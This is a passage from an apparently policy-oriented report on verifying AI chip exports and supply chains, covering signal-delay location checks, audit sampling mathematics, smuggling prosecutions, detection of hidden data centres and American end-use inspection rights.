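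Owners could probably tolerate this. Data centres already replace faulty chips, and Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre in which about 0.45 per cent a year needed replacing. BIS could also lend a spare while it examined the original. The embassies would have more to do, because they would need secure storage and staff able to recognise a replica or a swapped label. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore start in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

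A random draw can only pick chips that are on the register. An owner who never registered a chip would never have to present it for inspection, so these checks depend on something like the fab's list to show that the register is complete.

### Ten checks on exported chips

Return requests are one of ten mechanisms that Avellar and Grunewald think the United States could introduce within about a year. The first six in the table below check where a chip is, the next two check who has it, and the last two check what it is for. The ratings are from their paper.

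| Check | What it involves | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Tracing sampled chips through sales and shipping papers | Low |
| On-site inspection | Visiting the data centre and reading serial numbers | High |
| Remote video | Watching through fixed cameras | Medium |
| Guided video tour | Directing staff who carry a camera | Medium |
| Random return request | Calling in chips at short notice | High |
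| Signal delay | Timing a chip's replies to known servers | High |
| Closer customer checks | Searching corporate records for hidden owners | Medium |
| Audits of customer checks | Confirming that exporters do them properly | Medium |
| Line-of-business checks | Comparing the declared use with the buyer's business | Low |
| Cloud audits | Examining how much computing power customers receive | Medium |

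The high rating for on-site inspection needs some qualification. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance staff counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). American prosecutors allege that these were dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. At eight chips per server, the inspection would have missed the removal of nearly 17,000 chips. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that equipment works, and suggest verifying a powered-on chip's identity cryptographically, which isn't possible with a label.

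Video is cheaper but gives a cheat more ways to deceive auditors, including faking the live feed with AI. Auditors can respond by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code.

Customer checks happen before the sale, so they can stop a suspicious buyer but can't reveal what an approved buyer does later. The check on a buyer's line of business has a low rating, but it might have helped in one of the cases prosecuted in the US, where the alleged buyer was nominally a real-estate company.

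### Locating a chip by signal delay

Of the ten methods, only timing a chip's replies could monitor huge numbers of chips continuously without cameras or visits. Recent AI chips contain a secret key that they can use to sign a message, which proves which chip is answering. Engineers call this attestation. A landmark server, which is a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip a random message and times the signed reply.

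A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 400 km away, because the signal had to go there and back. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a round trip by fibre between a landmark in Singapore and a chip in Hong Kong would take at least 26 milliseconds.

A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one proves little because congestion and indirect routes also delay replies. Avellar and Grunewald warn that unusually fast private links could mislead the system. A cautious verifier could calculate the chip's maximum distance using the speed of light in air, about 300 km per millisecond, which no connection can exceed. The 4-millisecond reply would then place the chip within 600 km of the landmark, still far from Hong Kong. That calculation would not help if an attacker had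 copied the chip's key or taken control of the landmark.

Combining distances from several landmarks narrows the area where a chip could be. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that internet providers could help by supplying maps of their networks. But Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle with that radius covers about 1,250 square miles.

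This is usually enough for export control, which mainly needs to know the country. It is too crude to tell a declared data centre from an undeclared one nearby, which matters because Iraq hid its weapons programme next door to buildings that inspectors visited. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a landmark very close to the chip could give much greater precision. A verifier might therefore put one inside each declared data centre.

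The system would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Estimates of the time needed differ more. Avellar and Grunewald think about a year is enough, while Scher and Thiergart allowed two to four years.

The biggest gap comes before installation. A chip in a crate or a warehouse has no power or network connection, so it can't respond to the landmarks. If somebody diverted it during those weeks or months, the landmarks couldn't distinguish it from a broken chip or one still in storage. A verifier could set a deadline for each chip to make contact after shipping. If 100,000 chips went out and 3 per cent missed the deadline, inspectors would have 3,000 to look for, most of them probably still in storage rather than diverted.

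Developers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100. Nvidia also introduced a product called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that an open-source program on the customer's servers collects readings and sends them to a cloud service run by Nvidia. Fleet Intelligence works with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but offers attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

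On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use the tool. Nvidia gave no start date and didn't say which chip models the requirement covered. It said the tool was then monitoring more than 100,000 chips, a figure nobody outside the company has checked. At the end of 2025 Nvidia had about seven times that number of unsold chips of a single model.

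### How many chips get through

Nobody knows how many AI chips reach China illegally. Grunewald and Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand did so in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. This range is too wide to show whether enforcement is improving from year to year, but even 10,000 would worry a verifier concerned about thousands of chips.

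Court cases give firmer numbers, but only for the smuggling that investigators have found. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper on 8 December 2025. According to Cankaya, the smuggling network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

A much larger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors charged a senior vice-president of Super Micro and two associates. According to WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), prosecutors allege that the men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that at least $510 million worth went to China. At an illustrative price of $300,000 for an eight-chip server, $510 million would buy about 13,600 chips. Super Micro is not a defendant and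 says it is cooperating. One associate pleaded guilty in November 2026, the executive has pleaded not guilty, and the other associate is still at large.

EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five American cases, and the court in one case excluded key evidence. Taiwanese prosecutors have indicted nine people and allege that 74 of 130 servers reached China. The office of Senator Mike Rounds has cited reports of at least eight Chinese networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The chip smuggling bill would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. These payments could matter a good deal because an insider may know about a false delivery that no landmark server could detect.

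Lawful sales could move more chips than smuggling does, and an approved chip that nobody tracks afterwards is as much of a problem for a treaty verifier as a smuggled one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted its shipments of H200s to China.

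### Tighter enforcement in late 2026

Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which it describes as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

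That exemption could be a weak point. A CBS investigation found that some American companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). To apply the exemption properly, BIS would need to know who ultimately owns each buyer.

The rule also covers remote access to chips. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, access to a large amount of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Location checks can't enforce the licence requirement, because a rented chip stays where its owner declared it. The cloud audits in Avellar and Grunewald's list would be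 more useful.

On 23 November the Commerce Department put seven Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months when the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, about a year before the listing.

### Objections to tracking

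Nvidia's trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, argued in March 2026 that mandatory tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports tracking, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia has since decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which weakens the association's objection, at least for newer chips. The association has a better case when it says that nobody has tested tracking against a determined state.

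The industry also fears losing exports. But three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders that better verification would raise sales by speeding up export approvals, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), which relays an NBC report. The companies acknowledge that they would benefit. Tracking could make governments more willing to approve a sale, but it could also deter customers.

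Some customers don't want a foreign company or government to know where their computers are. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a chip could address part of this concern by timing signals itself and reporting only that it is in a permitted area. Fleet Intelligence instead sends data to Nvidia, which has not said whether BIS will see that data outside audits.

The fear of remote shutdown is harder to answer. Checking a chip's location does not require being able to switch it off, and TecnoAndroid describes Fleet Intelligence as read-only. Customers can inspect Fleet Intelligence's open-source code, but they can't inspect everything inside the chip or be sure that a later firmware update won't add new powers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips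 had any and argued that hackers could exploit a built-in kill switch.

When China objected to the new licensing rule in November 2026, its foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and its commerce ministry warned of disruption to supply chains, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*. A treaty would have to address both objections, since China is unlikely to accept location reports that go only to an American company. It might accept landmark servers run jointly by the two sides if each could examine the firmware that responds to those servers.

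### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for exported advanced AI chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's sources in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet passed this one or released the final text.

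The committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose the method. The department could require replies to landmark servers, but also periodic inspections or statements from the companies themselves. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so owners could prepare for them. That seems a serious weakness, given the alleged deception of Super Micro's inspectors.

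Rehman also objects to the deadline, which gives the department up to a year after the Act becomes law to impose the requirement. If the president signed it in December 2026, exporters could ship chips without tracking until December 2027. The committee's text applies when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so the requirement would apparently not cover a chip already abroad by then until somebody re-exported or transferred it.

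## How much of the supply chain an audit must cover

Inspectors at a declared data centre can learn a lot from a small sample. Suppose the owner has declared 100,000 chips and 1 per cent of them are missing. If inspectors pick chips from the list at random and go to look for each one, the chance that they find at least one gap is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *p* is the share of chips missing and *n* is the number they look for. With *p* at 0.01 and *n* at 300, the chance is about 95 per cent.

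The number of chips an audit must sample to detect a given percentage shortfall is almost the same at large and small sites. A sample of 300 is enough to detect a 1 per cent shortfall at a site with a million declared chips, where 10,000 would be missing, just as it is at a site with 100,000, where 1,000 would be missing. For a 95 per cent chance of detecting a shortfall, the sample has to be roughly 3 divided by *p*, the fraction of declared chips that are missing, so detecting a shortfall of 0.1 per cent would take a sample of about 3,000.

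The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every gap in their sample. Dummy servers, like those alleged in the Super Micro case, would make that difficult. If inspectors recognised only half of the fakes, a 1 per cent shortfall would look like 0.5 per cent, and a sample of 300 would expose it 78 per cent of the time.

A gap can also have an innocent explanation, such as the removal of faulty chips. At the replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a site with 100,000 chips would remove about 450 a year. Inspectors would need to see the repair records before accusing anyone.

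### Violations that bypass the declared sites

A sample of declared chips can't include undeclared ones. Let *c* be the probability that a violation passes through the sites a verifier covers, and *d* the probability that the checks there catch it if it does. The overall chance of detection is *c* × *d*, which can't exceed *c*.

If *c* is 0.8, a sample of 300 chips gives a 76 per cent chance of detection. A sample of 3,000 raises it to 80 per cent, and checking every chip on the list would raise it no further. Increasing *c* to 0.9 with a sample of 300 would give 86 per cent. After the first few hundred chips, a verifier would therefore gain more by covering more sites than by taking larger samples.

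Covering 80 per cent of all sites would give a *c* of 0.8 if violators chose their sites at random, but a state that knows where inspectors go will use the other 20 per cent, and *c* could then be close to zero. Something similar happened in Rwanda, where three exporters that ITSCI had suspended moved to a rival tagging programme.

### Combining several weak checks

A hidden batch of chips has to pass through several stages, and a verifier can check at each one. Suppose, for illustration, that memory suppliers' records have a 30 per cent chance of exposing the batch, packaging records 40 per cent, and a search for the data centre 50 per cent. If the three checks succeed or fail independently, the chance that they all fail is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21 per cent, so the chance that at least one exposes the batch is 79 per cent.

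One trick can defeat several checks at once. Suppose the state evades all three in 30 per cent of cases, perhaps because the same ministry controls the records and shelters the site. If the checks' overall detection rates are still 30, 40 and 50 per cent, their rates in the remaining cases must be about 43, 57 and 71 per cent. Together they would detect 93 per cent of those remaining cases, but only 65 per cent of all cases. If the two weaker checks caught nothing that the strongest missed, the combined rate would be 50 per cent.

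The checks on ore and centrifuge rotors in Iran shared a weakness because both depended on Iran's permission. Similarly, the meters in the fab, the count of rejected dies and the list of chip IDs all rely on a list of declared fabs, so an undeclared fab would escape all three checks.

The combined chance could also be well above 79 per cent if each check caught mostly what the others missed, because the three chances in the example add up to 120 per cent. A verifier adding a fourth check might do better with a weak one that relies on different people and records from the first three than with a strong one that relies on the same ones.

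### Counting the chips that already exist

Checks on production miss all the chips that companies bought before the checks began. Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to show that outsiders can account for only part of this stock. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owning company, and the data centres in its catalogue held 15 per cent.

The 20.2 million figure is almost certainly in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. A million Google TPUv7 chips, each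 about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

An inspector who confused physical chips with H100-equivalents could badly misjudge how many chips to expect. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, had about 520,000 of them at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI counts as 852,000 H100-equivalents. An inspector who expected 852,000 physical chips would think about two-fifths were missing. With older chips, the inspector would expect too few. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* counts 147,645 A100s as only 46,554 H100-equivalents.

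The 15 per cent figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 large American sites. Those sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that customers had received by late 2025. Their share of a 20.2 million total would be about 12 per cent.

Epoch AI has since catalogued many more sites. Its *AI data centers* puts coverage in September 2026 at 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power, across 86 sites. By 3 December, Epoch AI's estimate was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

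The amount of compute outside the catalogue has probably grown all the same. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) estimates that world capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that rate continued, about 48 million were running by early December 2026, and the 54 per cent outside the catalogue came to about 26 million, more than the estimated world total at the end of 2025.

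### Why untraced chips are mostly not hidden

Subtracting the traced chips from the total leaves about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten split these into 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million with other owners, some known and some unknown.

The traced chips appear to be those of the seven largest owners that Epoch AI tracks by name. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* gives Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle a combined 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 14.3 million H100-equivalents. Adding CoreWeave's 852,000 and about 550,000 for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brings the total to 15.7 million. An owner can therefore be "untraced" just because it is smaller than these seven.

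Many of the smaller owners operate quite openly, including dozens of cloud companies that specialise in AI and projects backed by national governments. The government-backed projects brought in 15 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Tesla told investors that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training that September.

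Delays create a similar gap between the chips sold and the chips running. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* assumes that chips take three months to go into service, and estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, about 4 million more than were running. Figures in Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* add up to about 4.5 million shipped in the last quarter of 2025. A verifier searching data centres at the end of that year would have found millions fewer chips than had been sold, simply because of this delay.

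Some of the remainder is hidden. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China in 2024 and 2025, and assumes none came from the chips it attributes to the largest buyers. If so, smuggled chips could make up 9 to 48 per cent of the remaining 3.36 million.

A chip may be hard to find even after it has been traced to its owner. A verifier who knows that Google owns 5 million H100-equivalents still doesn't know which buildings or countries they are in, and Epoch AI does not try to establish this in its ownership data.

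If all 4.5 million were in secret clusters of 10,000, they would fill 450 clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace most of the remainder, leaving around a million unaccounted for, enough for 100 clusters. An amount that small is very hard to detect with outside estimates. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from those of "other" owners, an error that had inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents.

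The sales figures are even more uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that most of its 90 per cent confidence intervals span a factor of about two. It covers only the five largest chip designers and does not subtract chips that owners have retired. A verifier would need the designers' actual sales records.

### How small a data centre can outsiders find?

Koopmanschap and Barten work out what would give away a data centre whose owner was making no effort to hide it:

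| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Places with similar cooling or power use | Can outsiders detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Smelters, fabs, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines | Mostly |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | With much more difficulty |
| 100 | About 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-size businesses | Not by its appearance or power use |

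Cooling equipment distinguishes the largest of these data centres because it is unusual on such small buildings. Ten thousand H100-equivalents fit in about 2,000 m², and in the United States only 3 per cent of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A data centre with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

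The 10 MW limit rests on one small test. Joshua Clymer, a researcher, wrote a program to detect data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it detected every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. A program that could detect half of all small data centres would still miss all four about one time in 16. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range, or slightly above it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

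Recognising a data centre in a satellite image is also easier than knowing where to look. Epoch AI usually starts with a news story, a company announcement or a permit, and a secret site would produce few of these leads. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers looked through images of the area and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. They matched the buildings on it to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

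Epoch AI warns that it may be missing many sites below 100 MW, ten times the limit in Clymer's test. A newly built 100 MW site could hold about 86,000 H100-equivalents, based on the ratio Epoch AI calculated for OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. Amazon's standard design can also hold tens of thousands of AI chips without the obvious outdoor fans that usually identify a data centre, although Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips draw more power.

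The figure of 10,000 chips for a 10 MW site is only approximate. Epoch AI estimates that each H100 needs 1,472 watts, including its share of the servers and network, so 10 MW would run about 6,800 of them. With newer chips, at the Abilene ratio, it would run about 8,600 H100-equivalents. Chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, according to an estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. If that continues for three years, a new 10 MW site could hold about 35,000 H100-equivalents and look the same from above.

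### What a state could do to hide one

A state could generate electricity for the site itself, so the site's power use would not appear in the utility's records. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each producing tens of megawatts or more. A state could also put AI chips in an ordinary data centre that already has the power and cooling. They cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 MW.

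Other search methods also have limits. Drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but the state can close its airspace. Training produces heavy traffic between chips, but that traffic stays inside the building, and the owner can disconnect the cluster from the internet. Seismic sensors might pick up vibrations from underground cooling equipment, but they have to be near the site, so they could help confirm a suspicion but not search a whole country.

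Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They say this range is very uncertain.

### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that a verifier should concentrate on chips, partly because a state could divide them among many small buildings. It might train a model at 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each instead of at one site with 100,000. Each small site would draw about 6 MW, below the 10 MW limit. Even if splitting the work added 30 per cent to the cost, a government determined to cheat could easily afford it.

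But 20 sites also give the verifier 20 chances to find one. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery, the verifier would find at least one 64 per cent of the time. At 10 per cent each, that rises to 88 per cent, and investigators who found one site might trace its staff or suppliers to the others. Using many sites would therefore help the state only if it made each one much harder to find. The independence assumption may be too generous to the verifier here as well, because a state with one good disguise would probably use it at all 20 sites.

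Searching for data centres would also be more intrusive than auditing chip production. If states had to declare every data centre above 5 MW, the list would include some that run classified government networks. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80 per cent of data-centre power in 2024 went to work other than AI, though the share has presumably fallen since. Inspectors would still have to look for AI chips inside each building. Chip production is much more concentrated. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabs that matter for AI chips.

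A register of chips, however, can't reveal chips that were never entered in it. A search for buildings can find such chips if enough of them are in one place. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend doing both, although they expect chip tracking to be more reliable. Hiding a large data center from both methods would require keeping its chips off the fab's list as well as disguising visible features such as cooling towers.

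Koopmanschap and Barten note that if every new chip is registered once an agreement begins, the search for hidden sites has to account only for older chips. If the world's stock of AI computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, chips sold by the end of 2025 would make up only 9 per cent of it by the end of 2027. They would still amount to 20 million H100-equivalents. Whether a verifier could ignore them depends on how much computing power a violation takes.

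### As less computing power becomes enough

If the world has *N* H100-equivalents and a violation needs at least *T* of them, a verifier has to account for more than 1 − *T*/*N* of the stock to rule out a violation. The table sets *N* at 20.2 million, the figure for the end of 2025, and treats each H100-equivalent as one chip. The third column gives the random sample needed for a 95 per cent chance of noticing that *T* chips are missing, assuming that owners have declared the whole stock.

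| Amount that matters (*T*) | Share to account for | Random sample | Clusters of that size in the untraced 4.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 95% | 60 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 600 | 45 |
| 10,000 | 99.95% | 6,000 | 450 |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | 60,000 | 4,500 |
| 100 | 99.9995% | 600,000 | 45,000 |
| 16 | 99.99992% | 3.4 million | 280,000 |

The 15.7 million traced H100-equivalents are 78 per cent of the total, which is too few even for the first row.

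The last row is based on a real proposal. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in several draft agreements, and one by Scher and colleagues from 2025 would monitor clusters of 16 or more H100s. Proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre would require licences starting at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, respectively, or about 50 and 500 H100s at their peak 8-bit rate. Their bans start 100 times higher, at about 5,000 and 50,000 H100s.

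Ordinary breakdowns would make very small shortfalls hard to detect. If owners replaced 0.45 per cent of 20.2 million chips a year, about 91,000 would leave service. To rule out a shortfall of 1,000 chips, a verifier would have to confirm what had happened to nearly all of the 91,000.

The number of chips needed for a violation is also likely to fall. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of capability about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. If 100,000 H100s were enough for a violation when an agreement began, about 11,000 would be enough after two years and 1,200 after four. Over those four years, the share of all chips that a verifier had to account for would rise from 99.5 to 99.994 per cent, even if nobody made another chip. Scher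 and Thiergart add that progress could speed up if AI systems take over some of the research.

The falling threshold would matter less if governments cared only about the most capable models at any given time, because developers with the most chips will probably keep building those.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the monitoring of known ones does, because each known chip can be checked individually no matter how low the threshold falls. I think they are right about chips already in the register, but the sampling figures suggest that the work of checking even those would grow quickly unless chips reported their own locations.

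### What to declare at each stage

To account for 99.95 per cent of the world's AI chips, a verifier would have to compare each declaration with a total that someone else had recorded for other reasons, because it could not reach that share by visiting sites one at a time. The table lists the best such comparison at each stage of the supply chain.

| Stage | What owners must declare | Independent total | Best check | Remaining gap |
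|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals and silicon | Nothing, for the purpose of counting chips | None precise enough | None worth the cost | A hidden fab needs too little for anyone to notice |
| Chipmaking machines | Every lithography machine, with its serial number and location | Makers' sales, service and parts records | Reading serial numbers on site | Unrecorded resales and machines from undeclared makers |
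| Fabs | Finished wafers, working dies and rejects | Wafer purchases and machine meters | Counting rejects and watching their destruction | Fabs that nobody declared |
| HBM | Stacks made, and every buyer | Packaging plants' purchase records | Matching stacks to finished packages | Old stockpiles, new suppliers and chips that use ordinary memory |
| Advanced packaging | Packages finished and scrapped | Dies and HBM stacks delivered | Linking each die's ID to a package | Packaging lines that nobody declared |
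| Chips in transit | Each chip's holder and destination | The fab's list of IDs | A deadline for the chip's first reply after shipping | Weeks or months in crates and warehouses |
| Declared data centres | Every AI chip, by ID | The register of owners | Random checks on working chips | Dummies, and customers who rent chips remotely |
| Chips older than the rules | The whole stock on the day the rules begin | Chip designers' past sales | Tracing sales to owners, then searching for sites | Untraced chips, especially in small clusters |

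An audit can leave out silicon production, the first row, because almost none of the world's silicon goes into AI chips. Skipping a stage in the middle would weaken the audit much more, because auditors use the total from each stage to check the next. Counting rejects confirms the number of working dies, which limits the number of packages, which limits the number of chips that owners should have registered.

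A company auditing its own purchases needs to cover only the rows from packaging to the data centre, and only for the chips it bought. A verifier checking a state needs to cover every row below the first, though the machine row is probably less urgent if the state has no chip industry.

The last row is the only one that gets harder to check while governments negotiate, because resellers close, companies delete old invoices, and used chips are resold without a record. Nvidia and the other designers could preserve their sales records before any government has agreed to rules that would use them.

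## Who would inspect, and with what rights

Chip designers could hand over old sales records without letting anyone into a building. Most of the other checks, from reading serial numbers on lithography machines to counting rejected dies, require an inspector with a right to enter the site. The United States comes closest to having such a right today, because it attaches conditions to the goods it exports.

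### American visits to foreign buyers

An end-use check is a visit by American officials to a foreign company to confirm that it is a genuine business and is using American goods as it promised. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the year to September 2025, all but 54 after the goods had shipped. Export control officers stationed at embassies and consulates did about 88 per cent of them. At a congressional hearing in early 2026, Democratic congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove said there were 11 of these officers, according to *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. That works out at about 147 checks each, or roughly three a week, and the checks cover all controlled goods, not just AI chips.

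Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* describes how a visit works. The company first receives a letter, usually from the American embassy, with a list of the transactions in question and a request to arrange a date. The officer reads the invoices and customs papers, then asks to see the goods or proof of where they went. A foreign company that accepts controlled American goods takes on a legal duty to produce these records.

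The officer can't force entry, but BIS can put a company that won't account for its goods on the Unverified List, which slows further American exports to it and removes some exemptions from licensing. If the company's government is blocking the visit and the check is still incomplete 60 days after the listing, BIS starts proceedings to move the company to the much harsher Entity List.

China allows these visits under a 2004 agreement that is still classified. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) describes the terms in a report that argues for tougher controls. The agreement permits one full-time officer to make checks inside China. American officials must request a visit within 180 days of shipment, compared with up to five years elsewhere. The Chinese government has to accept each request, and the wait between request and visit can exceed 100 days.

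The 180-day limit is too short for AI chips. If a server takes three months to go into service, as Epoch AI assumes, American officials have only about three more months to ask to see it running. An owner could leave it in place until the seventh month and then move it without risking a new request.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) gives yearly figures for checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong:

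| Fiscal year | Exports | Checks | Exports per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |

If BIS had chosen which shipments to check at random in 2024, a smuggler who sent 100 shipments would have had about a 1 per cent chance of having at least one checked. The real chance was probably higher, because BIS picks shipments it thinks are risky, and many of the exports in the total are of no concern to anyone. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which compares checks with licences rather than shipments, found an average of 55 checks a year between 2016 and 2021 for about 4,000 active licences, or just under 1.5 per cent.

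The jump in 2023 may show that the threat of listing works, but China also ended its coronavirus lockdowns around then, and the figures can't separate the two causes. BIS introduced the 60-day rule in October 2022, at the start of fiscal year 2023. Matthew Axelrod, then its head of enforcement, credited the change with getting visits scheduled promptly, according to Caixin Global's *US Commerce Department Verifies More Chinese Trade Entities After Policy Shift* (2024). But in The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024), he dated the improvement from the end of the lockdowns.

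BIS did not always use the access it had. Of the 642 checks in the table, 99 were still open in its records when the auditors looked. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, on goods worth $1.75 million. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year, and in 13 cases staff had failed to put companies with bad results on a watch list. BIS managers learned about the backlog from the auditors, partly because their software can't send reminders. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations.

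Since November 2026, foreign governments have had another reason to cooperate. Under its new rule on remote access, BIS will consider import restrictions, extra licence requirements and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. This threat may persuade governments to allow more end-use checks, but every check starts from a known transaction, so officers would not know to inspect a fab that bought its machines second-hand through a front company.

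### Supplier audits and Pax Silica

Companies can also get access to each other's sites by contract. Diaz Trade Law advises exporters to require customers to confirm deliveries by serial number, cooperate with American checks and promise not to resell without consent, and to make any breach end the contract. A toolmaker could add a right to see its machine where the customer installed it. The smelter audits described earlier depend on a similar bargain, since smelters admit auditors to keep their customers.

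A contract binds only the companies that sign it, so someone who buys the machine at auction five years later has no obligation under it to the maker. The maker also has mixed motives, because it may lose a customer if an audit finds diversion.

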